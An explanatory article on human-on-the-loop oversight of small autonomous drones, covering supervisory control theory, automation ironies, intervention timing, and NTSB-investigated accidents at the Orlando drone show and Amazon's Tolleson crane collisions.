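# Human-on-the-loop oversight of small autonomous drones: hazard analysis and the limits of supervisory control

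## What it means to supervise a drone instead of flying it

A small drone is an uncrewed aircraft weighing under 55 pounds (25 kg). The term usually also covers the ground equipment and the radio link, so engineers write sUAS, for small uncrewed aircraft system. Small drones deliver medical supplies, search rivers for missing people and watch fires. Many no longer need anyone to steer them. Onboard software follows the route while a person watches on a screen and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement human-on-the-loop oversight. The person at the screen is the supervisor, whatever their official title.

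Supervising a drone is appealing because nobody has to control it manually for the whole flight, and a person can still overrule the software. How much safety the ability to overrule adds is hard to tell, and it depends on whether the supervisor notices a problem, understands it, and has a command that reaches the drone soon enough to help.

### The aircraft, its link and its fallbacks

The autopilot is the onboard computer and software that keep the drone stable and on course. On more capable aircraft the software also chooses what to do next. One example is DroneResponse, a research system for emergency missions, which Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) used to test screen designs in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Its drones carry a camera, GPS and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software is always in one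 state, such as searching or tracking, and rules govern when it switches to another. When the vision software detects a person with enough confidence, the drone switches from searching to tracking without a human command.

A Wi-Fi or LTE mobile network link carries video and status reports to the supervisor and commands to the drone. Links slow down and sometimes drop out, so every drone needs a fallback, an action it takes automatically when part of the system fails. It can hover, land on the spot, or return to base. The autopilot in DroneResponse flies the drone back to its launch point when the battery falls below a set level or the signal is lost. An operator can instead set the drone to land at the nearest prepared pad.

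No fallback suits every situation. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a man-overboard search that came out of discussions with the US Navy. If a drone that can float finds the victim and no other drone or rescue crew is near, the system switches off the return to launch. The drone stays until its battery dies, then lands in the water and serves as a beacon. Returning would save the drone but lose the victim. Still, a supervisor may have good reasons to switch the return back on, and this is one of the decisions that needs human judgement.

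### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" was originally literal. A sensor measures something, a controller reacts, a motor or valve changes what was measured, and the sensor measures again. A person between the sensor and the motor is in that loop.

Baum and Laux define the distinction more strictly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without them, and on the loop if the process produces its result by default but they can prevent, modify or override it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the taxonomy, treats this as a difference in kind, not degree. In practice, the two can be told apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

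In a hypothetical delivery, a drone carries medicine from a pharmacy to a house three kilometres away, and halfway there its camera detects smoke across the route.

With a person in the loop, the software plans the route and waits for approval before takeoff. When the drone reaches the smoke, it hovers, sends a proposed detour to the screen and waits for approval again. Over the garden, it hovers until the person confirms that the ground is clear. If the person has stepped away from the screen, the medicine does not arrive, and eventually the battery runs low and the fallback takes over.

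With a person on the loop, a drone delivering medicine takes off, flies around smoke and lowers the package by itself. The supervisor sees the detour on a map and can pause the drone, reroute it, land it or take manual control. Any of these actions is an intervention. If the supervisor isn't watching, the drone continues the delivery and may hit an obstacle its software missed.

When the person is out of the loop, the flight looks the same from the street, but either nobody is watching or the person watching cannot get a command to the aircraft. Somebody may read the flight log the next morning, which *What UI Design Can Do* calls asynchronous oversight. This can improve the next flight but cannot change the one already flown.

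Real operations mix these arrangements within a single flight. Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop whenever their sign-off is mandatory, even if it has become routine. By that definition, a supervisor who must approve the route and then watches the drone fly it is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the flight. The supervisor's role also depends on what the drone is permitted to do by itself. In the river searches that Agrawal and colleagues model, a drone with a high level of autonomy starts tracking a possible victim at once, while one with a lower level first asks for confirmation. If the radio link drops, the supervisor is out of the loop until the signal returns. The label therefore applies to a particular decision at a particular moment, and using it for a whole aircraft or company hides these differences.

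*Humanwashing* (2026) objects that placing a human in, on or next to "the loop" communicates little about what the person controls. The complaint seems fair for drones, because "on the loop" means that an override exists, but not that anyone could use it in time. Baum and Laux do credit the supervisor who watches an entire flight without intervening, on the ground that this person would have stopped a bad one. An operator, however, needs to prove that the supervisor would have done so.

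### Supervisory control

The engineering idea of supervisory control is older than small drones. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report for the US Navy's research office, defined it as a situation in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works to achieve them automatically. For a drone, "deliver this to that garden" is a subgoal, and while all goes well the supervisor never needs to give a lower-level order such as "tilt four degrees left."

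Sheridan divided a supervisory control system into two computers. One is with the human and handles plans, displays and commands, while the other is with the task and runs the fast control loop. For a drone, these are the ground station and the autopilot. The supervisor sees the flight and sends commands only through the link between them, which may carry too little information or deliver it late.

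Sheridan also listed the supervisor's six jobs: plan, teach the machine by giving it commands, monitor it, discover when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience. In the medicine delivery, the supervisor plans by choosing the address and the areas to avoid, then teaches the drone by entering them. There is ample time for both before takeoff, but the supervisor has to discover failures and intervene during flight, with no control over the pace. In a later short statement in *Automation*, Sheridan compared the role to management and doubted that any single model could describe it.

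Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, make the same distinction for drones. An operator who controls a drone gives inputs directly to its flight, navigation and payload systems, while a supervisor delegates those inputs to the automation and gives higher-level directions, for instance by reviewing a plan that the software has proposed. They add that in some conditions the supervisor may have to override the automation and return to low-level control, which can overload the person if the system's designers did not allow for it.

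### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that moment is so difficult. The paper is mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove them. But designers also make errors, which later cause operating problems. And they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of rare and difficult cases, often with little support.

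Automation takes over the easy work, so operators lose practice. Manual skill fades without use, fine timing most of all, and so does knowledge of how the system behaves. A former expert who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect when taking control, and then be unable to tell whether the odd response comes from the original fault or from the overcorrection. Operators also need to know what the system is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

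Lisanne Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automatic system well. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer works faster and uses more variables, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may even hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A drone's autopilot can hide a weakening motor this way, keeping the track on the map straight until there is no thrust left to spare. Bainbridge added that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may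 need the greatest investment in operator training.

In her argument about chemical plants, Bainbridge allowed one simple solution, which was to let the machine shut itself down where that is easy and cheap. She gave an aircraft in the air as a case where this does not work. A small multirotor falls between these cases. It can hover or land quickly, which no airliner can, but landing on a busy road is hardly a shutdown in her sense. Lack of manual skill may be a bigger problem for drones than it was for her plants. She worried that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, but a person hired to watch delivery drones may never have flown one by hand.

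Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper of the same name, concluded that the problems she described remained unresolved. Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency, and used accidents as evidence. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley, a human-factors researcher, described the problem more generally. She argues that as automation becomes more reliable and robust, its overseers become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully, which she calls the automation conundrum.

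Despite the conundrum, better software can still make flying safer, but by less than the gain in reliability suggests. In an invented example, an autopilot fails on ten flights in a thousand and the supervisor rescues nine of them, leaving one unrescued failure. A better autopilot fails on one flight in a thousand, but the supervisor, now less alert, rescues only half of those failures, leaving 0.5 per thousand flights. Software that is ten times as reliable has made the operation only twice as safe. An operator who assumed that the supervisor would still rescue nine in ten would expect 0.1 unrescued failures per thousand flights, a fifth of the actual rate.

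### How supervision fails

Supervision can fail through lapses of vigilance or over-reliance on automation. A lapse of vigilance is a failure to keep noticing what happens on a display that rarely changes. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how attention slackens during long routine monitoring, and a rare hazard then suddenly demands a great deal of it. Over-reliance on automation means trusting the machine more than the evidence warrants. A slide deck from the National Academies divides it into complacency, in which people stop looking at the process, and automation bias, in which they follow the automation's recommendations without looking at the data behind them.

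Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. During a drone search, a supervisor might perceive that one aircraft has descended and slowed down, understand that it did so because its camera detected mist, and predict that at this speed it will not finish its search area before the battery runs low. Situation awareness can fail at any of these levels, and a supervisor can lose the second or third while still seeing everything on the screen. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley attributes the loss to problems of monitoring and trust, changes in the feedback people receive, and the passive way people process information when they are watching.

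Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which state the automation is in, and so about what it will do next. In the man-overboard search, for example, a supervisor who does not realise that return to launch is off will wait in vain for the drone to come home when its battery is low.

Alarm overload occurs when alerts arrive faster than a person can sort them. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse the operator. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang saw something similar in a design exercise in which 26 students reviewed recordings of simulated missions, with several drones explaining their own behaviour on screen. They report that 83% of the students could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events. The figure is weak evidence of how professionals would cope on a live mission, but it prompted a redesign. The new screen showed a full explanation only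 for decisions in which the drone's confidence fell below a threshold, and marked the rest with a coloured border.

That remedy has a drawback. In one of the recordings, a drone misidentified a ball as a person and began to track it. Had it done so with high confidence, the new screen would have left out the full explanation. Barshi, writing about automation, uses Dekker and Woods's phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for such machines. When the machine is silent, the human has no cue to step in. Designers therefore have to balance the risk of too many messages against the risk of too few, and no setting removes both.

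The loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described shows when the supervisor takes manual control. Responsibility is unclear at handover when each party assumes that another is in charge. This can happen between two people at a change of shift, or between a person and the software. Johnson and colleagues describe an easily overlooked case in which a supervisor approves a plan, some time passes before the drone carries it out, and the designers have never decided who checks that the plan still makes sense. Sheridan also listed "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation alienates people from their work.

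### Hazards and safety cases

None of these failures hurts anyone by itself. A supervisor can daydream through a quiet flight without incident. Safety engineers therefore distinguish the lapse from the hazard, which is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. A drone flying too close to a building is in a hazardous state, but it may take a gust of wind to cause the loss, which is the collision.

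Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system could reach such states, preferably before anyone builds it. Some methods focus mainly on parts that break. Johnson and colleagues use a method that treats safety as a control problem, which lets them find accidents in which every part works as designed and a person approves the right plan too late.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) applies the idea to small drones. The setting matters because an argument that holds over farmland may fail over a school. If the argument relies on a supervisor to prevent a collision, it must show that the supervisor would have time to do so.

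### The timing of an intervention

The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment at which an intervention still prevents harm. An intervention prevents harm only once the aircraft has actually stopped or turned, so the drone's own response has to go into the sum. For an intervention to be of use:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and act + link delay + the drone's response time < intervention window

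If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and an obstacle comes into view 200 metres ahead, there are 10 seconds before the drone reaches it. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements.

| Step | Time taken | Time elapsed | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor notices the obstacle | 3 s | 3 s | 140 m |
| Supervisor understands that the drone will not avoid it | 4 s | 7 s | 60 m |
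| Supervisor decides and presses a button | 2 s | 9 s | 20 m |
| Signals cross the link | 1 s | 10 s | 0 m |
| Drone brakes or turns | 3 s | 13 s | too late |

The intervention takes 13 seconds, but only 10 are available. Even though everyone in this example is awake and adequately trained, the command reaches the drone just as the drone reaches the obstacle, before it has begun to slow down.

Slowing the drone to 15 metres per second would give the supervisor a little over 13 seconds before it covers the same 200 metres, which is barely enough. At 20 metres per second, a sensor that detects the obstacle at 300 metres would give 15 seconds. An operator could also train supervisors to pause the drone first and work out the problem afterwards. That removes the 4 seconds of understanding and brings the total down to 9, but it causes many needless stops. An alarm that cuts noticing from 3 seconds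 to 1 isn't enough by itself, because the total is still 11 seconds and the supervisor has only 10.

The human delays also vary the most. The estimate of three seconds to notice a problem holds only if the supervisor is looking at the right part of the screen. Noticing could take far longer after forty uneventful minutes, or with several other aircraft to watch. An average response time shorter than the time available is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the collisions will come from the slow responses.

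For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, or not building the system if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, the drone in the example needs to detect and avoid obstacles by itself. The supervisor has a better chance of handling problems that develop more slowly. When a battery runs low, DroneResponse first raises an alert and only later starts the return to launch, which may give the supervisor time to read the map and choose a closer landing place.

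A command can arrive in time and still be wrong. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) points out that people who see poorly, lose their bearings or become distracted may order a drone into the terrain, another drone or a person on the ground. It proposes software that checks and constrains the operator's command before the drone carries it out. Such a check may well be worth having, but it leaves less time for the command to take effect.

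## Two accidents under supervision: the Orlando drone show and the Arizona crane collisions

The times in the braking example were invented, but two accidents in the United States provide real ones. On 21 December 2024, drones in a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell, and one badly injured a seven-year-old boy. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Software was steering the aircraft in both accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

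### How a drone light show works

In a light show, hundreds of drones each fly a preplanned path so that their lights form pictures in the sky. One person supervises the whole swarm and is called the remote pilot in command under US rules, though nobody steers any single drone. At Lake Eola, the company Sky Elements flew Uvify IFO drones, which have four propellers, measure about 11 inches (27 cm) across and weigh 2.18 pounds (1 kg), according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

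Before the drones can fly their paths, someone has to enter the show's centre point and heading, the direction the show faces, into the software. Moving the centre shifts every path, and changing the heading rotates them all.

A geofence, a boundary that exists only in software, limits how far a drone can stray. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), signed for Sky Elements that August, requires two geofences. A drone must return home or land if it crosses the inner, soft fence, and switch off its motors if it crosses the outer, hard fence. The company must keep spectators off a strip of ground outside the hard fence, and must calculate the strip's width from how far a drone could travel while falling without power.

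### Setting up at Lake Eola

The pilot told investigators that the day's set-up was standard. The crew laid out 500 drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the northeast corner of the lake, ran preflight checks, and confirmed that the show computers all had the same current programming. Then about five drones would not accept the launch data. The crew worked through the usual Wi-Fi checks and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime. They restarted the whole fleet to make it "show ready", and all but two drones showed green. They removed those two, armed the rest, and began the countdown.

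Green seems to have meant that each drone was ready to fly, but it did not mean that the show was in the right place. The NTSB published preliminary findings, and Jordan (2026), in the WFTV news report *NTSB*, covers the agency's final report of September 2026. Together they describe five errors that nobody caught before takeoff.

| Setting | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | About 5 m from the intended spot | The software gave drones the wrong flight paths |
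| Heading | Off by about 7° | The show moved about 18 m closer to spectators |
| Position update after the crew adjusted the centre | Reached 498 of the 500 drones | Two drones kept different positions |
| Launch file with the final flight paths | Never sent | Drones took off without their final paths |
| Geofence | 5 m, where the company's standard was 1 m | A smaller safety area |

Five metres is about 18 times the width of one of these drones. If the software assigns each drone a path based on its position in the grid, an error of that size could give many drones the wrong paths, and some would have to cross each other to reach them. This mechanism is an inference, but it is consistent with the investigators' finding, reported by Jordan, that several drones crossed paths during takeoff.

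A heading error displaces drones more the farther they are from the centre of the show. Turning a show by 7° moves a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m, and a point 150 m away by about 18 m. The far edge of a large show can therefore be well out of place while the drones on the ground look almost right.

The geofence setting appears to be how far a drone may stray outside its planned area before the fence acts, so a 5-metre setting lets a drone get closer to the crowd than a 1-metre one. Sky Elements had reduced the setting from 5 m to 1 m only 12 days before the show, according to Jordan, and the pilot had not updated the laptop.

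How much each error contributed is less clear. In its preliminary report, the NTSB attributed the uneven takeoff to the missing launch file and a show centre that was "not completely aligned." In its final report, the NTSB formally determined that the accident's probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. These explanations may describe the same mistake, although the NTSB does not make that connection in either report. If someone moves the centre late in the set-up, the drones need new paths calculated from the new centre, and they would not have those paths without the file.

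The two drones that missed the position update may have been the same two that the crew removed before launch. If so, the incomplete update was a sign of a careless process but could not have caused a collision.

### Less than a minute in the air

The NTSB put the accident at about 18:30, on a clear night with 10 miles of visibility and a wind of 6 knots, so weather is an unlikely explanation. The drones rose in uneven layers. As their lights came on and they moved towards the first picture, they shifted position and height, and some collided. Video shows many drones falling and one flying fast towards the audience.

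FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives the final report's account of the drone that hit the boy. The drone was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet (42 m), hovered briefly, and began to descend after "a falling impact was detected", which presumably means another drone had fallen onto it. It reached 66 mph before it crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed, at impact, was about 45 mph. The boy needed open-heart surgery.

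Neither the preliminary report nor the press accounts of the final one give the intervention window, but these figures allow a rough estimate. An object dropped from 42 m reaches the ground in about three seconds, ignoring air resistance. The drone's slanted path would lengthen that time, but it may have had power for part of the descent, which would shorten it. Either way, the pilot had a few seconds between the collision and the injury. The supervisor in the braking example needed nine seconds to notice, understand and press a button with one aircraft to watch, whereas the pilot at Lake Eola had nearly 500, in the dark.

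A light drone with four arms meets a lot of air resistance, so it probably could not reach 66 mph by falling alone from that height. The motors may have driven it downwards until it crossed the geofence, then cut out, after which the air slowed it to 45 mph. If so, the geofence worked, and the boy was hurt anyway because the drone kept moving after it lost power. The extra 4 m in the geofence setting probably mattered little by itself, since a drone at 66 mph covers that distance in about a seventh of a second. The 18-metre shift of the whole show is more serious, but the published accounts do not establish whether the boy would have been out of reach if the show had been aligned.

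An accident in the UK with the same type of drone ended similarly, but no one was hurt. The AAIB, the British air accident investigator, describes a swarm of 540 drones flying within an area about 50 m across, with a clear zone extending another 60 m in every direction. One drone climbed out of formation to 196 m, left the geofence, and switched off its motors as designed. A supervisor could do little once it was falling, and it landed in a hedge 50 m beyond the clear zone. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of position and height. Its software calculated that the drone was descending and applied thrust to climb.

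### Whether the pilot could have stopped the show

In Orlando, there was an earlier chance to stop the show. The uneven layers at liftoff were a sign of trouble before the drones moved to the first picture and collided. The drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute in total, so a supervisor had at most some tens of seconds to act. One trained to stop the show at any uneven takeoff might have done so in time.

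But that supervisor would have had to see the problem. The NTSB wrote that "it was noted" that the layers did not lift uniformly, without recording who noted this or when. The drones lit up only as they moved to the first picture, so for part of the climb an observer on the ground would have been looking for small dark aircraft against a night sky. The ground control station gave the pilot telemetry, the drones' status reports. But if its display compared each drone only with the path stored on it, a drone correctly following the wrong path would have looked normal. The published accounts do not describe the display in enough detail to show whether it worked this way.

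After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on telemetry and let the show continue. He judged this the safest course because of the steps needed to pause the show, the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air, and the paths they would have to fly. He had worked about 300 shows over three years, according to FOX 35 Orlando. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident.

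His reasoning is plausible. A paused swarm hovers in place, and drones that then go home may have to pass through each other's airspace, which is dangerous if their positions in the plan are already wrong. But the uneventful finish is weak support for his decision, because another collision could have been likely and still not happened. The surviving drones also completed the show in an area that was still rotated towards the spectators, inside a fence with the wrong setting. The operator identified the rotation afterwards, from aircraft logs, so the pilot probably didn't know about it when he weighed the risk of continuing.

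The FAA's current certificate for Sky Elements leaves less to judgement. The pilot must hold the show and land the drones if five or more behave abnormally, not counting those carrying out a normal fallback. The pilot must land the show immediately if three drones hit the hard fence, if one catches fire, or if two collide and do not enter their normal fallback. A show like the one at Lake Eola would very probably meet the collision condition within its first minute. The NTSB's preliminary report does not record whether the waiver in force in December 2024 had similar thresholds.

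An immediate landing might have protected people from the later stages of the show, but it would almost certainly have come too late for the boy, who was hit seconds after the collision that brought the drone down.

Watching could not have corrected the alignment either, because an observer has no reference line in the sky from which to measure 18 m. The crew could have found the error on the ground by comparing the centre and heading in the software with the actual position of the drones. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the pilot told investigators that delaying the show by five or ten minutes to repeat his checklist could have prevented the accident. He might have been right, although the person who entered a number often has trouble seeing that it is wrong. Jordan reports that investigators found Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings before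 launch.

### What changed after Orlando

City officials cancelled a second show planned for 20:00 that evening, citing "technical difficulties", according to ClickOrlando's *FAA investigating after drones collide, fall into crowd* (2024). The boy's mother sued the city and Sky Elements, and court records show a proposed confidential settlement that a judge still has to approve.

Sky Elements accepted the NTSB's findings and said its established procedures "were not followed that night." In its statement to FOX 35 Orlando, the company listed its changes: two certified pilots at every show, signed preflight checklists, independent verification of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. It had earlier proposed more time on site before shows to reduce time pressure.

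The first three of these closely match conditions in the FAA's August 2026 certificate. A second certified pilot must agree to the final show plan and the checklist, and both pilots must sign. Any change to a setting that could affect the flight area, the fences or the direction of flight requires a fresh evaluation and a new checklist. This last condition addresses the Lake Eola accident most directly, because the crew there adjusted the show's centre and restarted the fleet shortly before takeoff. The FAA also applied the second-pilot condition, in nearly the same words, to another operator in a waiver for shows of up to 1,000 drones (FAA, 2026).

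A second pilot helps only if he or she checks the settings against something other than the first pilot's laptop, because otherwise both could read the same wrong centre point from the same screen. For some aircraft, the Sky Elements certificate allows a "Virtual Co-Pilot process" in place of the second crew member and leaves the details to the company's handbook. If the process relies on a person elsewhere, that person would need a trustworthy measurement from the site to catch an error of 5 m.

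The certificate permits up to 18,825 drones at a site near Blue Ridge, Texas, with one visual observer for every 500. A full-size show would need 38 observers. Observers can warn the pilot of an intruding aircraft or a drone out of place, but the flight plan still has to be right before takeoff. The FAA has also authorised Sky Elements to fly again at the Universal Orlando theme park, which stopped using the company's drones after the accident, according to WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones*. In January 2026 the company backed a trade body, the Drone Light Show Alliance. Dallas Innovates covered its launch and first industry standards in *Backed by Sky Elements, Drone Light Show Alliance Launches Out of Dallas* (2026).

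The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found a related weakness after a swarm accident at Docklands. *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* reports that the ground control software could not actively alert a pilot when the wind exceeded the limit, and that the operator had no system to ensure that all its pilots could use every feature of the software. The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show and single-aircraft test flights to measure the wind. As in Orlando, a qualified pilot could start a show without a clear warning that something was wrong, though the missing information at Docklands was about the weather rather than the plan.

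### Two drones and one crane in Tolleson

In the Amazon accident, two MK30 delivery drones flying separately hit the crane one after the other. The MK30 has six motors and exceeds the 55-pound limit for a small drone, but supervising it raises the same questions. Both were making commercial flights from a delivery centre about 1.25 miles (2 km) southwest of the crane, on a route planned at about 200 feet (61 m) above the ground.

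NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, lists the investigations of both aircraft as factual reports, which set out events without giving a probable cause. Together, the two reports provide an unusually exact timeline.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at the job site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from a rooftop and identify no obstructions |
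| 07:30–08:00 | The crane's crew raises the boom |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's flight data ends, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone climbs and departs |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, about 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon normally scanned the surroundings from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning crew finished before the crane's boom went up, so their scan was accurate at the time. The boom had been up for at least an hour and 49 minutes when the first collision happened. With scans at 07:00 and noon, an obstacle that goes up just after the first scan can stand for about five hours before anyone from the company looks for it. A scan at 09:00 would have found this crane three-quarters of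 an hour before the first drone left.

The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197.3 feet, almost exactly the height of the planned route. He put the impacts lower, at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's data shows it at about 200 feet when the recording ends. The records contain no explanation for the difference. It affects any analysis of what the drone's sensors might have detected, but on either account the planned route had no useful clearance above the boom.

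According to the NTSB records, a battery came out of the aircraft and caught fire, but nobody at the site was hurt. However, Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports of one person treated for smoke inhalation. The crane had paint marks but no structural damage.

### The nine minutes between the collisions

The flight data shows that the second drone began to fall nine minutes and one second after the first drone's recording ended. It left the delivery centre seven minutes and 22 seconds into that gap and flew for 99 seconds before it hit the boom. This contradicts a police sergeant's initial statement, reported in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), that the drones were flying "back to back", which suggests they were too close together for anyone to have saved the second.

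The intervention window for the first drone is unknown because the records don't describe what Amazon's supervisors saw on their screens, how far away the drone could have detected a boom, or whether anyone had a live camera view. The route's straight-line distance and the flight time imply an average speed of at least 20 metres per second (45 mph). At that speed, a supervisor who first saw the boom 200 m ahead would have had the same 10 seconds as the supervisor in the braking example. It would have been unreasonable to rely on a person to prevent the collision.

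The second drone's collision was easier to prevent, because seven minutes was plenty of time to keep the drone on the ground. The supervisor needed to know only that a drone had vanished on the route the next one was about to take, not that there was a crane. Holding the departure was the easiest intervention. Even after takeoff, a command to pause or turn back could have worked during most of the 99 seconds, provided the supervisor had such a command and the link was up.

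It is unclear whether anyone knew the first drone was lost before the second one hit the crane. The crane operator knew that something had struck the boom, and he had stopped work to examine it when the second drone hit. The NTSB Reports record doesn't mention any call from him to Amazon, or any number he could have called. Amazon's system should have stopped receiving the first drone's status reports at about the moment its recording stopped, but this is an inference, since investigators took the flight data from the recovered aircraft. The record doesn't show whether an alarm sounded, who was watching, or what that person was allowed to do.

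Several explanations fit the known facts. The system may have raised no alarm, or it may have raised one that nobody noticed. A supervisor may have noticed and treated the loss as a radio fault, or may have started to investigate without realising that the next drone was about to leave. The software may also have dispatched the second drone without asking anyone. The remedy differs in each case. A clearer alarm would fix the first problem but do little for a supervisor who already knew a drone was missing and had no instruction to stop the others.

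The dispatch software could guard against all of them by holding every departure on a route as soon as it loses an aircraft there without explanation, and releasing them only when a person has found the cause. This rule would sometimes delay deliveries unnecessarily, because radio links drop for harmless reasons and the missing drone may reappear, but the disruption seems modest if the hold is short. The flight to the crane takes under two minutes, so after seven minutes without contact it is no longer reasonable to assume a harmless dropout. The NTSB records contain no mention of such a hold, although that does not prove Amazon lacked one.

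### Amazon's response and later accidents

Amazon paused deliveries in the area and said the next day that it would resume them on Friday, two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). The FAA and the NTSB had just opened their investigations. The NTSB released its preliminary findings later that month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

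The company said that an internal review had found no system faults, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news. More inspections should mean that new cranes are spotted sooner. But if every component worked as designed, then the design allowed two aircraft in a row to fly into a large stationary object in daylight, with 10 miles of visibility and no wind. The review's finding also leaves the second departure unresolved, since better inspections would make such a departure rarer but would not prevent it.

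Another MK30 later clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported that the FAA investigated, but the NTSB called it a "non-action event" and declined to investigate. Cables are much harder to see than cranes, from a rooftop or from a drone, so scanning for obstructions is a weaker defence against them. The accident blog adamreport (2026) also lists an MK30 accident in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026, but it marks its information as preliminary, and the listing alone is not evidence about supervision.

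### Attention, information, time or preparation

The Orlando accident was mainly a failure of preparation. The pilot and crew launched the show with the wrong centre, the wrong heading and an outdated geofence setting, and the company had no second person whose job was to find such errors. Poor information made this worse, because the green indicators on the crew's screen showed only that the drones were ready, not where they would fly. The crew then had little time to act, with perhaps tens of seconds between an uneven takeoff and the first collisions, and a few seconds between a collision and a drone hitting the boy. There is no evidence that the pilot's attention lapsed during the flight. A more alert supervisor might have stopped the show a little sooner, but only if stopping it was safe.

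The first Tolleson collision also began in preparation, with a survey that was almost three hours old. The map did not show the crane, so even a supervisor who watched the map constantly would have seen a drone on its planned route at its planned height.

Amazon had more than seven minutes before the second collision to connect the missing aircraft with the next departure, but no person or automated system did so. The cause may have been a lapse of attention, inadequate information, or the company's failure to decide what a supervisor should do when a drone disappears. Determining which would require the ground station's log for the minutes after 09:49:03, including any alarms it raised, and an account from whoever was on shift.

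## Hazard trees built for human-on-the-loop drones

Investigators did not trace the Orlando or Tolleson accident to a broken part. Engineers often begin a hazard analysis by listing a system's parts and asking how each could fail, which can miss accidents like these. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) instead looked for hazards where a person and a small drone's software affect each other. The team came from the University of Notre Dame, Johannes Kepler University Linz and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman.

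### Hazards without a faulty part

Engineers usually go through the parts using failure mode and effects analysis. For the throttle stick on a handheld controller, an engineer might write that it could jam, snap or send a wrong signal, then record the effect and severity of each failure. Fault tree analysis works in the other direction. It starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of control, and traces the causes down to events whose likelihood engineers can estimate.

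Both methods can include people, but neither forces the analyst to be specific about them. *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk*, from Airbus's Project Altiscope, modelled drones that fly away from their operators and found that degraded radio links and compass errors were the most significant predictors of lost control. It also called for better training and certification to reduce human error, even for a fully autonomous fleet. That is sensible advice, but a designer can do little about "human error" without knowing which action went wrong, when, and what the drone was doing at the time.

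In one accident listed by the Flight Safety Foundation, software on a Kansas State University drone switched its target height from 500 feet above the ground to 500 feet above sea level, and the drone began to descend. All of Kansas is higher than that, so if the drone was flying in its home state, its target was underground. A visual observer did not tell the pilot the drone's height until it was down to 150 feet, too late for a command to climb to prevent a hard landing. A list of component failures would include the software fault but probably not the late warning, although an earlier warning might have saved the aircraft.

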